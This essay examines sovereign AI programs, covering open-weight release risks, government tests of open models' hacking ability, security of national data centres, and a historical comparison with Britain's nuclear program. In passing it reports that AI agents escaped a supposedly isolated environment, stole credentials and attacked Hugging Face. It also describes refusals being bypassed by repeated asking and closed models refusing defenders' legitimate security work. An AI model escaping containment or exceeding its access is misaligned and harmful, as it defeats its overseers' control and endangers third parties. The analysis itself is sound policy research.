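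Public funding also gives a government influence that it lacks over a privately funded company. Without passing a law, it can make safety tests a condition of the next grant or shipment of chips. South Korea disqualified Naver from its contest for using Chinese components, and it could just as easily disqualify a team that refused to let outside experts test its model for dangerous abilities. However, the contest does not score safety separately.

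## Do sovereign programs put dangerous capabilities in more hands?

A developer that skips safety tests can still monitor its customers while the model stays on its own servers. It can't monitor other people's use of the model once it publishes the weights, a spy or criminal steals them, or researchers change jobs and rebuild what they know for a new employer. Publication spreads a model furthest because anyone who can rent enough hardware can then run it. Thieves have reasons to keep stolen weights to themselves, and know-how is of little use without the chips to train a model. Many sovereign developers have chosen to publish their weights.

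### Why sovereign developers publish their weights

Many governments wanted their own AI because someone else could cut off their access, and open weights solve that problem. In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026), Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, says that customers in regulated industries ask above all for "business continuity". Stock argues that nobody can cut off access once the weights are public.

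A follower also gives up less revenue by publishing its model than a leader would. Few customers will pay for exclusive access to a model that trails free Chinese ones, though they may pay for help with running and adapting it. Publicly funded universities have another reason to publish, which is to let outsiders check how they built a model. The Swiss team behind Apertus, for example, released its training data and methods along with the weights in September 2025.

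### What a developer gives up by publishing

The developer of a closed model can monitor users, ban some of them, repair a failed safeguard and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently ends this control because copies stay on private machines, as Britain's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training. The institute's testers didn't need to undo it in China's DeepSeek V4 Pro, because they could get past its occasional refusals of hacking tasks by asking again a few times.

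Mistral held back the weights of Large 4 for about three weeks in October 2026 while security companies, vetted partners and state authorities tested a version with looser restrictions. The published model refuses 96.6 percent of malicious hacking requests, which Mistral says is the highest rate it has measured among open models. Kimi K3 refused 94 percent in the same comparison. Yet when British and American government testers told Kimi K3 to develop attacks, its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A high refusal rate on standard lists of harmful prompts therefore seems a poor guide to what a model will do as a hacking agent. Mistral's figure also applies only until somebody retrains the model.

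### How well open models can hack

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the government tests of Kimi K3. The two institutes published it on 23 July, four days before the model's weights were due to be released. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to running any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, and GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking, scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which the best closed models reached about half the time.

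The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded from this that it could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once someone had given it access to the network. Real networks would usually be harder to attack, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

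Open models are catching up with closed ones at hacking. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models that were four to seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. UK AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have equally capable models without safeguards. UK AISI does not predict whether open models will match the sudden improvement that closed models made in April 2026.

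Distillation may partly explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind at writing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A model trained on closed models' outputs could pick up general skills but learn little about exploits, perhaps because closed models usually refuse to write them. If so, a developer that relies on distillation is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous hacking skills by accident and would have to train for them.

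### When a middle-power release would matter

Attackers can already download Kimi K3, so another open model gives them something new only if it is better than the best existing one in a dangerous field. A cheaper model could also help them, but price is no longer much of an obstacle. UK AISI estimated that a full attempt at the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

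In September 2023 the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, which topped Hugging Face's ranking of open models. The release was probably harmless, because Falcon was weaker than GPT-4, and even GPT-4 was poor at hacking. Apertus was well behind the best open models when it came out, so it gave attackers no new capabilities.

Mistral's Large 4 is a less clear case. Downing (2026) reports in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the October preview ranked behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Stock calls the final version the best open model for cybersecurity, but Mistral's own chart shows it scoring 51 percent on an independent cyber index, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57 percent and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56 percent.

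That index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) designed to measure defensive work, tests whether a model can find, reproduce and patch vulnerabilities. It doesn't require a working exploit, so it can't show how Large 4 compares with Kimi K3 as an attacker. On one part, which involves reproducing and patching real flaws, the preview scored 82 percent, the highest of any model at the time. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Large 4 may therefore have been the best publicly available model for reproducing a flaw, which is also an early stage of an attack. A test such as ExploitBench would show whether it can complete the later, harder stages.

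The open model with the highest general score may not be the best at hacking. Moonshot says it removed hacking data from the training data for that model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says Moonshot was unusually frank for a product launch about how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write exploits, but notes that outsiders could not check the company's figures before it published the weights.

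Moonshot says it aims to avoid releases that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). This standard is weak because the frontier includes closed models. A company could meet this standard and still publish a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, giving criminals an ability that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations.

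In October China also proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities. If Chinese developers stop publishing models that are better at hacking while Mistral keeps training its models for cybersecurity, a European release could become the most dangerous open model even if it remains well behind the best closed models. Mistral would then need to compare its models with the open model that is best at hacking before each release, since their rank on a general index would be a poor measure of the danger.

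### Biological weapons

It is harder to tell whether an open model would add to the danger of biological weapons. UK AISI warns that its estimate of the gap in hacking ability does not apply to other abilities. A gap of several months would also give less protection in biology, because a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, while a software company can patch a flaw within days.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On average, the experts estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks will cause a catastrophe within five years, even if developers and governments take practical precautions. But this category combines biological weapons with hacking, and a catastrophe could mean $100 billion in losses instead of a million deaths, so the estimate could largely reflect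 fear of an expensive cyberattack.

Experimental evidence is more reassuring. In a trial that the research group Active Site published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those involved in making a virus. About 5 percent of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with 7 percent of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though this could have been due to chance. The trial used leading models from mid-2025, and Large 4 is probably at least as capable overall, so the result is weak evidence about models much better than Large 4.

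The open models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large 3 refused none of the AI Safety Index's dangerous virology questions, so refusals provide little protection here. A middle-power model that answers the same questions adds to the danger only if its answers are better than theirs.

Removing dangerous material before training could protect an open model for longer. Researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, and UK AISI reported in 2025 that small models trained without such material still lacked that knowledge after extensive retraining on hazardous biology texts. Only teams that train from scratch, as the Swiss did, can use this method, because when a government adapts Qwen, Alibaba has already chosen the training data. In this respect, a more ambitious sovereign program could be safer than a cheap one. However, a user can still give the model a dangerous paper and ask for help understanding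 it.

### Can national data centres protect secret weights?

Anyone can download Large 4, so nobody needs to steal it. Theft matters for a program that keeps a stronger model secret, especially an allied project near the frontier. The think tank RAND set out five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The highest aims to withstand the most determined operations of the most capable states, and RAND expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. RAND's recommendations include keeping weights on a few tightly controlled systems, limiting who can access them and guarding against disloyal staff.

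Engineers can also restrict how fast data leaves the building. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 22 hours over a connection of 100 megabits per second, but would need three months at one megabit per second. Anthropic adopted limits on outgoing data in May 2025, but its security standard at the time was not designed to stop a state that specifically targeted the company.

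Governments publish little about the security of their new data centres, but many are unlikely to do better than Anthropic. Public supercomputers usually let large numbers of researchers log in remotely, which is nearly the opposite of what RAND recommends. In May 2020 intruders used stolen university logins to break into several European supercomputers, apparently to mine cryptocurrency in some cases. The Swiss centre where researchers later trained Apertus had to close outside access. Operators have had six years to improve their security since then, but a foreign intelligence service would be a much stronger opponent than those intruders.

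A government could build a separate, isolated site and have its intelligence agencies vet the staff, which a private company can't easily do. But isolation can fail. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 started in an environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agents obtained credentials and found a previously unknown vulnerability on the way. As AI agents with these skills become cheaper, more groups will be able to attempt thefts that once required a state.

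The most valuable model weights in a national data centre may belong to American companies. If OpenAI or Anthropic rents space in South Korea to serve customers, it will probably have to keep copies of its models there. A frontier model could then leak because of poor security, even if South Korea's own models never come close to the frontier.

### What hired researchers bring with them

Experienced staff can bring know-how to a new developer quickly. Mistral's three founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, started the company in April 2023 and released their first model the same year. Leicht's allied project would hire thousands of people from American laboratories, partly to learn techniques that those laboratories keep secret. The laboratories can do little to prevent this because California does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a rival, though they can still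 sue over stolen trade secrets.

Skilled staff can also make do with fewer chips. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips, just over 0.1 percent of the number in Leicht's budget. Techniques that a frontier project imported from American laboratories could therefore help much smaller developers, and would spread further whenever its staff left for start-ups or other governments.

But researchers from Anthropic or OpenAI also know how those companies test their models and protect their weights. That knowledge could make a sovereign program safer than one that learned everything itself, provided the program hires some people specifically for that knowledge and gives them authority over releases. Leicht's project could bring in both kinds of knowledge, though managers in a hurry would be tempted to hire mainly people who can speed up development.

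### Do open models help defenders more?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its staff tried to respond using Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Nolan reports that the models' safeguards blocked much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from China's Z.ai. The June suspension of Fable had shown that defenders could also lose access to a closed model entirely. Mistral argues that losing access during an attack can be a serious security risk, and that defenders should be able to run a model under their own rules.

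The Hugging Face case is good evidence that open models help in an emergency, but weaker evidence for a sovereign program, because the open model that helped was Chinese and already available. Stock replies that China could restrict future models and that a developer could alter a model to leak its users' secrets. China's October proposal makes such restrictions more plausible, and a power company might reasonably refuse to rely on Chinese software for its defence. An open European model is useful insurance against both risks.

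Some defenders can get this benefit without published weights. Before releasing Large 4, Mistral gave vetted partners a version with fewer restrictions. A government could likewise host a model on national servers and let hospitals, power companies and emergency response teams use it. Washington could not suddenly switch off such a service, and the operator could still detect misuse. But small companies and the volunteers who maintain open-source software might not get access. Moonshot makes a fair point that open models let more people inspect old software that otherwise gets little attention.

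Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find, and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that frontier models may already find vulnerabilities faster than organisations can fix them. A bank with a large security team can act on what an open model finds, but a small hospital may have nobody to install the patches. Kimi K3 can already attack weakly defended networks like that hospital's.

The defenders' case is therefore strong for releasing a model that is no better than existing open ones at hacking or biology, because its release gives attackers little and protects users from being cut off. The case is much weaker for a model that could write exploits Kimi K3 can't. Its developer could give it to vetted defenders first and publish the weights after they have had time to fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

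## What happened to safety when Britain was cut off from American nuclear technology?

No government has yet responded to losing access to American AI by building its own frontier model, so evidence on how careful such a government would be must come from other technologies. The closest precedent is Britain's nuclear program. The United States stopped sharing most nuclear secrets with Britain in 1946, Britain built its own bomb, and in 1957 one of the two reactors that made its plutonium caught fire. This history only partly supports the idea that an ally that loses access will race and grow careless.

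### From the Quebec Agreement to the McMahon Act

In September 1941, Britain became the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb. Brown writes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that the British thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. A year later the American effort had overtaken theirs, and Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant.

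Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec on 19 August 1943 to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb, because building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime resources (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). They also agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. In 1944 Roosevelt promised Churchill "full collaboration" after the war, but he never told anyone in his government, and the promise came to nothing.

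The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it, ended the partnership. Its main purpose was to move American nuclear work from the army to a civilian commission, and McMahon's first version offered some scientific exchange with other countries. Congress tightened the bill after news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The final Act allowed the death penalty for passing on restricted data, which included civilian information. The Quebec terms were secret, and Congress's atomic energy committee did not learn of them until the following year, so the promise they contained could not influence the bill. Britain lost access largely because of an American domestic decision, as did the allies that lost Fable in June 2026.

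### A bomb that Britain wanted anyway

Britain was planning a bomb before the McMahon Act. At the end of 1945, about eight months before the Act, the government asked the engineer Christopher Hinton to design and build plutonium plants (Gowing's 1974 official history, excerpted in *Canada's Plutonium Contribution to Britain's Nuclear Weapons Programme*). A small group of ministers approved the weapon itself in January 1947. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, told them that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had made a similar argument in 1941, saying that he did not want to be at his neighbour's mercy however much he trusted him. The Act made a British program harder and more urgent, but Britain would probably have wanted one anyway.

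The cut-off was also incomplete. In January 1948 Britain, the United States and Canada agreed a *modus vivendi*, in which Britain gave up its say over the use of American bombs and let the United States have more uranium. In return, Britain received technical information in selected fields, including health and safety but not weapons. Notes for a US State Department briefing describe the arrangement as informal and interim, so that it did not need the Senate's approval.

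According to a December 1949 newspaper report, Papers Past's *Partnership In Atomic Weapons*, negotiators had drafted a much bigger deal under which Britain and Canada would give up making bombs and the United States would share its research secrets. Two months later Klaus Fuchs, the head of theoretical physics at Britain's nuclear laboratory, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Brown thinks the chance of a joint program was already small, and Fuchs's exposure ended it.

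Meanwhile Hinton was working to a deadline of March 1952. In 1949, with research six to twelve months behind schedule, he wrote that the urgency "demands that we take risks which are quite abnormal". He was mainly worried that his factory would not work, rather than about safety, because he had to design a plant to extract plutonium on the basis of test-tube experiments with a few milligrams of it. The plant worked, and Windscale produced its first plutonium metal on 31 March 1952. Britain tested a bomb off the Australian coast that October.

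Gowing judged that the scientists and engineers were "remarkably successful" in protecting workers and the public during these years. The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the program from 1954, commissioned her history, but her judgment is still evidence that the cut-off did not make Britain reckless from the start.

### Why the Windscale reactors could burn

Britain built its two plutonium reactors, or piles, at Windscale on the north-west coast of England. Each was a huge block of graphite with uranium fuel in horizontal channels. The graphite slowed neutrons to keep the nuclear reaction going, and the reaction turned some of the uranium into plutonium.

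The American plutonium reactors at Hanford used water for cooling. Hampshire (2025), in *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1*, explains that British planners rejected water because an interruption in the flow could force them to evacuate more land than Britain could spare. They chose air, which fans blew through the core and up a chimney about 120 metres high. A sealed system using pressurised gas would have taken longer to build. A shortage of land and time, rather than ignorance of American methods, led to a design in which the air that cooled the core could also feed a fire.

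The chimney filters at Windscale, its most important safety feature, owed something to the contact with Americans that survived the McMahon Act. In 1947 Terence Price, a new recruit to the Harwell research laboratory, calculated what a fire in a pile would release. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the chairman of the design committee told him not to be silly, because nobody could filter two tons of air a second. But John Cockcroft, Harwell's director, returned from a trip to the United States convinced that the piles needed filters. Hinton's office called them "Cockcroft's follies", and the builders had to put them at the top of the chimneys because construction was already well advanced.

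The designers also did not know that energy stored in the graphite could escape suddenly as heat if too much built up. *Windscale Accident* (Ragheb, 2017) describes how neutrons cause this storage by knocking the graphite's atoms out of position. Operators learned to release the energy deliberately, in a procedure called a Wigner release after the physicist Eugene Wigner. They shut down the pile, reduced the air flow and then ran the reactor briefly at low power to warm the graphite. Once it was hot enough, its atoms began to move back into place, and the heat they gave off spread the process through the core. The thermometers were in the wrong places for this procedure because engineers had positioned them for normal operation, when different parts of the core were hottest.

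The demand for bomb material reduced the piles' safety margin. In 1948 the military chiefs asked for 200 bombs by 1957, but Britain had only fourteen in 1956. The fuel's aluminium cans had fins that carried away heat, but the aluminium absorbed neutrons that the reaction needed. Lowry (2017) quotes an account of workers clipping a million of these fins by hand in 1950, under time pressure.

In July 1954 the Cabinet decided to build a hydrogen bomb, which required tritium. The piles made tritium from cartridges of a lithium-magnesium alloy that burns easily. The cartridges absorbed neutrons, so operators switched to slightly enriched uranium to compensate. These changes affected how heat was distributed in the core and created more ways for a fire to start.

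### The fire

On 7 October 1957 operators shut down Pile No. 1 for a Wigner release. The next day they thought the release was dying out, so they heated the core again, although parts of it were still getting hotter. On 10 October the temperature was still rising, so they turned up the fans to cool the core. Radiation alarms then went off in the chimney. When workers opened a fuel channel, they saw that the fuel was on fire. It had probably been burning for two days.

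That evening the fire was affecting about 150 channels. Workers used steel rods to push fuel out of the surrounding channels to make a firebreak. They pumped in carbon dioxide, with little effect. On the morning of 11 October they used water as a last resort, although it could have caused a hydrogen explosion and blown out the filters. Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, then switched off the fans and watched the fire die. According to the official account, the water put out the fire, but Hampshire attributes this to the loss of air.

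William Penney, who led the work on the bomb itself, chaired the inquiry. His committee interviewed 37 people and examined 73 exhibits, according to the journal record of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. It concluded that the main cause was the second heating, which the operators had applied "too soon and too rapidly". Most likely, a uranium can burst and its contents caught fire, though the committee could not rule out that a tritium cartridge had started the fire.

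The historian Lorna Arnold put much less blame on the operators. In *Windscale 1957*, she writes that the accident "had become inevitable" by the time they had to deal with it (Arnold 1992, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International). The manager in charge had fewer than a hundred words of written guidance on Wigner releases, and nobody had clearly defined who was responsible for safety. These were management failures that better knowledge of American reactors would not have fixed.

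### How much harm it did

In 1960 an official assessment, *The Nuclear Reactor Accident at Windscale-October, 1957*, put the release of iodine-131 at 20,000 curies, or 740 terabecquerels. The modern estimate is 1,800 terabecquerels, about two and a half times as much. Iodine-131 was the main danger because it passes from grass into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid, where it can cause cancer, especially in people exposed as children. The authorities banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles, and the ban lasted 44 days in the worst-affected places.

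The filters caught most of the radioactive material that the fire sent up the chimney, according to World Nuclear News' *UKAEA works on Windscale*. They worked much less well on iodine, because much of it was vapour rather than dust. The 1960 assessment estimated that only 2 curies of strontium-90 escaped, but part of the difference between the strontium and iodine releases arose inside the reactor, where the fire released iodine about a hundred times more readily than strontium.

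Estimates of the death toll come from models, since nobody can identify the individual victims. One common figure is about 100 deaths from cancer in the long run. *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I released during the Windscale nuclear reactor accident* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier prediction of about 60 thyroid cancers, eight of them in the affected parts of Cumbria, the county around Windscale. The study followed 4,709 people born between 1950 and 1958 in the two most contaminated areas of the county. Five developed thyroid cancer between 1981 and 2020, compared with about seven expected from the rate in the rest of Cumbria. The numbers are too small to rule out harm from the fire, but they make a large local effect unlikely.

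### Why Macmillan withheld the report

The fire came at an awkward time for Harold Macmillan, the prime minister. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October, and American leaders suddenly felt vulnerable. Macmillan took the opportunity to ask President Eisenhower to restore nuclear cooperation. The two leaders announced on 25 October that their countries would work together again, and Penney finished his report the next day.

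Macmillan praised the report's "scrupulous honesty, even ruthlessness", but kept it secret. *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* (Davies, 2017) quotes the radiation expert Richard Wakeford as saying Macmillan feared that the failings described in the report would jeopardise the talks. Macmillan also worried about public confidence in the nuclear program. On 8 November he told Parliament that he was "anxious to give the House and the country the fullest possible information" (Hansard, 1957), but he published a less technical version with an introduction that partly blamed unnamed staff. The full report stayed secret until January 1988.

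The cover-up was only partial. The public knew about the fire and the milk ban within days, and according to Nuclear Engineering International, the published summary was faithful to the findings. But even Hinton, who had built the piles and now ran the electricity industry, did not receive the full report. A frank account of what had gone wrong would clearly have been useful to him, since he was about to oversee a new generation of nuclear power stations.

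### What the 1958 agreement restored

Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. It let them exchange nuclear materials, technology and information, including weapon designs. It is still the broadest such agreement the United States has with any country. Congress had changed the law to allow these exchanges, but only with allies that had made substantial progress on their own weapons. Britain qualified partly because it had tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957.

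There is little evidence that the agreement made British reactors safer. By the time it took effect, the Atomic Energy Authority had decided to abandon Pile No. 1, and it never restarted Pile No. 2. The government created a nuclear inspectorate because of the fire, not the agreement, though the inspectors at first had no power over the Authority's own sites. In some of the early exchanges, the Americans learned from the British. According to an American report in an archive kept by ICAAD, American teams visited Britain in the summer of 1958 to learn about the fuel for Calder Hall, a newer British plant. Since the fire and the agreement came only nine months apart, nobody can cleanly separate their effects, but the fire seems to have done far more for safety.

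### Was the cut-off to blame?

The best evidence that the cut-off contributed to the fire comes from a manager of the Pile 1 building, who told the environmental group Bellona that the British might have avoided some basic misunderstandings if they had known more about Hanford. This is plausible, but Hanford's reactors were cooled by water. Brookhaven, a laboratory near New York, had more relevant experience because it ran an air-cooled graphite reactor and carried out Wigner releases on it. The manager was also speaking decades later and had a reason to prefer an explanation that did not blame his colleagues.

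The American program's safety record was mixed, which suggests that a lack of American knowledge was not the main cause of nuclear accidents. Hanford released roughly 700,000 curies of iodine-131 in routine operation, most of it in the 1940s, largely because the plant processed fuel before the iodine had time to decay. That is about fourteen times the modern estimate for Windscale. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force and contaminated inhabited islands in the Pacific. On the other hand, *Airborne Radioiodine* lists four reactor accidents that released significant amounts of iodine, and the only American one is Three Mile Island, at a civilian power station in 1979. No American plutonium reactor had a fire like the one at Windscale.

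The Soviet record was worse. In September 1957, less than two weeks before the Windscale fire, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a plutonium plant in the Urals. The authorities evacuated 10,000 people and did not acknowledge the accident until 1989. Canada was also subject to the McMahon Act and did not build a bomb, but a 1952 accident badly damaged the core of its research reactor at Chalk River.

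Four programs are too few to isolate a cause, but haste to make weapons probably did more damage than the cut-off. The American and Soviet programs were also rushed, and both exposed the public to serious contamination. Britain's hurry had several causes. Brown attributes the decision to build a hydrogen bomb to fear of a Soviet attack, worry that the United States might start a war and a wish to remain influential. Britain would have had all three motives even if the two countries had kept sharing secrets.

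The cut-off may have mattered more because it helped keep a third weapons program going. If the 1949 deal had succeeded, Britain would have stopped making bombs, and ministers would have had no reason to push the piles so hard for plutonium and tritium. The independent program also weakened American control over the spread of nuclear knowledge. In a letter published by the Wilson Center (1954), the British government said circumstances had changed since 1948, when it promised to consult its partners before giving classified information to other countries. It said it now had a large amount of such information that it had discovered by itself.

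### What carries over to AI

Most sovereign AI programs are less likely to be rushed than Britain's bomb project was. Their developers can read a large public literature on safety and study models that others have published, whereas Britain had to rediscover much of what the Americans already knew. Few of the programs have a military deadline. The comparison fits better for a secret defence program, or for a coalition that rushed to build a frontier model after losing access to foreign AI technology.

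Britain's experience supports sharing safety information even with countries that a supplier state won't trust with the technology itself. The 1948 arrangement tried to do this, but safety information is hard to separate from weapons information. Knowing how graphite behaves in a plutonium reactor helps a country run the reactor safely and also helps it make a bomb. AI has the same problem. A detailed account of how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026 would help other developers secure their own test environments, but it might also help an attacker.

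Macmillan's secrecy suggests that an ally would have a reason to hide its accidents, particularly during negotiations, if Washington made access to its best models depend on the ally's safety record. An agreement could reduce that temptation by requiring both sides to report serious incidents and promising that an honest report would not by itself end access.

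## Do guarantees and threats stop allies from building their own weapons?

Britain kept its bomb after American cooperation resumed in 1958, but most American allies that considered nuclear weapons ended up without any. The United States promised to defend them, with its own nuclear weapons if necessary, under what is called a "nuclear umbrella". Similarly, an ally that accepted a guarantee of access to AI would have to rely on American models instead of building its own.

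American protection did not stop some allies from considering nuclear weapons of their own. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, notes that twelve of the 27 states under that protection explored or pursued them during the Cold War. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, counts five of fourteen NATO allies that had at least considered them by the 1970s, compared with one of the seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Soviet allies had much less freedom to act on their doubts, so the difference doesn't mean that Soviet promises were more convincing.

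### France and West Germany

French officials began planning for a bomb at the end of 1954. President Eisenhower had recently adopted the New Look, a strategy that relied more on nuclear weapons and less on troops, and French commanders concluded that only countries with such weapons would keep control of their own defence. They were also disappointed that the United States had not used nuclear weapons to help them in Indochina. In 1956 the United States took a hard line against France and Britain when they attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal. In 1959 President Charles de Gaulle asked Eisenhower whether his successors would risk American cities to keep Paris free. France tested its first bomb in February 1960.

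Washington opposed France's nuclear program, partly because it feared that West Germany would follow, but it had little to threaten France with. Lanoszka points out that the French economy grew about twice as fast as Britain's between 1950 and 1973. By 1965 France was exchanging its surplus dollars for gold, which put pressure on the dollar. De Gaulle rejected an American proposal for a Multilateral Force, a NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several countries. He withdrew France from NATO's military command in 1966, and by the end of the decade Washington was seeking French cooperation on nuclear weapons. Britain, whose economy was weaker, kept its bomb but came to depend on American missiles.

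West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory. In July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that America's top military officer wanted to cut the US Army by a third. That autumn Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, wrote that American troops would almost certainly leave within four years. By the end of 1957 his government had quietly joined France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons. De Gaulle cancelled the project six months later because he did not want to arm West Germany.

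After that, West Germany hedged by building a civilian nuclear industry that could have produced plutonium for weapons and by resisting drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The United States offered West Germany a place in the Multilateral Force and, after abandoning that plan, a seat in a NATO group that discussed nuclear strategy.

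American officials also warned that troops might leave West Germany unless it bought enough American weapons to offset the cost of stationing troops there. The warning achieved little even on weapons purchases. In the first year of a 1964 agreement, West Germany paid only $267 million of a promised $1.14 billion. West Germany signed the NPT in November 1969, soon after Willy Brandt became chancellor, and ratified it in 1975.

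### South Korea and Taiwan

In 1970 President Nixon, who wanted Asian allies to do more for their own defence, announced that one American division would leave South Korea, cutting the American force there from 61,000 to 40,000. President Park Chung-hee had sent about 50,000 soldiers to Vietnam, partly because he believed this would keep the Americans in Korea, and he called the announcement a "profound shock". That August his government founded two agencies to look into making nuclear weapons, and a program was under way by 1972. South Korea signed a contract for the design of a French reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, and arranged to import a Canadian reactor.

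American officials discovered the program in late 1974. They threatened to cut off finance for Kori 2, a planned nuclear power station, when South Korea was importing more than half its energy. They also pressed its foreign suppliers, and France withdrew its help with the reprocessing plant. President Ford assured Park that the remaining American troops would stay. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975.

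Two years later President Carter announced that he would withdraw the troops after all. He later dropped the plan, but Lanoszka thinks the announcement may have led South Korea to resume some of its nuclear work in secret. South Korean scientists were still violating international nuclear safeguards in the early 1980s.

Taiwan had even more reason for doubt. China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, and Taiwan's president, Chiang Kai-shek, already expected the United States to make peace with China. Taiwan began a weapons program in 1967 and bought a Canadian reactor that could produce at least ten kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year. When it tried to buy a reprocessing plant from a West German company, the United States objected and the West German government stopped the sale.

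The Carter administration demanded that Taiwan give up its plutonium and end any work that could lead to a bomb. Taiwan agreed, but in 1978 the Americans found a secret program to enrich uranium, the other route to bomb material, and shut that down too. Taiwan's president complained that the United States treated his country "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

The United States could hardly reassure Taiwan, because it was about to end their defence treaty to recognise China. In the 1980s Taiwan started to build another facility for reprocessing experiments. The work stopped only after Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, defected to the United States and revealed it. The United States then forced Taiwan to close the Canadian reactor by threatening to cut off its supply of heavy water.

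### Threats, troops and dependence

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that reassurance alone can't stop an endangered ally from building nuclear weapons, because the ally can never be sure what its protector will do in future. The protector must also threaten to abandon the ally if it continues, and promise to stay if it stops. This works only on allies that depend heavily on the protector for their defence.

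Gerzhoy's main case is West Germany. In February 1968 Walt Rostow, the American national security adviser, told a leading member of the chancellor's party that a West German bomb would break up the alliance and might lead to the country's destruction. Gerzhoy considers such threats decisive. Lanoszka replies that West Germany had already decided against a bomb of its own, and that the politician left Rostow's threat out of his report to the chancellor. The next chancellor, Willy Brandt, signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty largely because it would help him improve relations with Eastern Europe.

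These are strong objections to giving Rostow the credit. But Brandt and his predecessor, Kurt Kiesinger, both believed that West Germany could not hold out against its allies forever. An ally that relies on another country's army can see the danger of defying that country without being threatened. Lanoszka's evidence therefore weakens Gerzhoy's account of how the pressure worked more than it weakens the claim that dependence made West Germany give way.

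Lanoszka argues that troops matter most because soldiers on the ground are more convincing than a written promise. South Korea supports this, since its program followed a cut in American troops while American nuclear weapons remained in the country. Norway fits less well, because it bordered the Soviet Union and hosted no American bases, yet showed little interest in a bomb. Lanoszka attributes this to difficult terrain and domestic politics. France and Taiwan sought nuclear weapons even while American troops were on their soil. Allies seem to react most strongly when they lose a particular form of support they had come to count on.

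Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, put more weight on a state's strength. In their theory, a state gets nuclear weapons only if it faces a grave threat that no reliable ally covers and is powerful enough to complete a weapons program. This helps to explain why France succeeded and Taiwan did not. The theory explains West Germany less well, as Miller points out, because the United States had stationed hundreds of thousands of troops there and shared its fear of the Soviet Union.

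It is puzzling that dependent allies started nuclear programs at all if they could expect Washington to punish them. Miller suggests they did not expect harsh treatment, because the United States had no reputation for enforcing restraint until the 1970s. Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that a nuclear program can strengthen a protector's commitment, which is another possible explanation. South Korea gave up its reprocessing plant and, for a while, had a promise that US troops would stay.

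### What the statistical studies add

Four countries are too few to show how allies usually behave, so political scientists have also looked for patterns worldwide. Their data typically have one entry per country per year, recording whether the country was exploring, pursuing or acquiring nuclear weapons.

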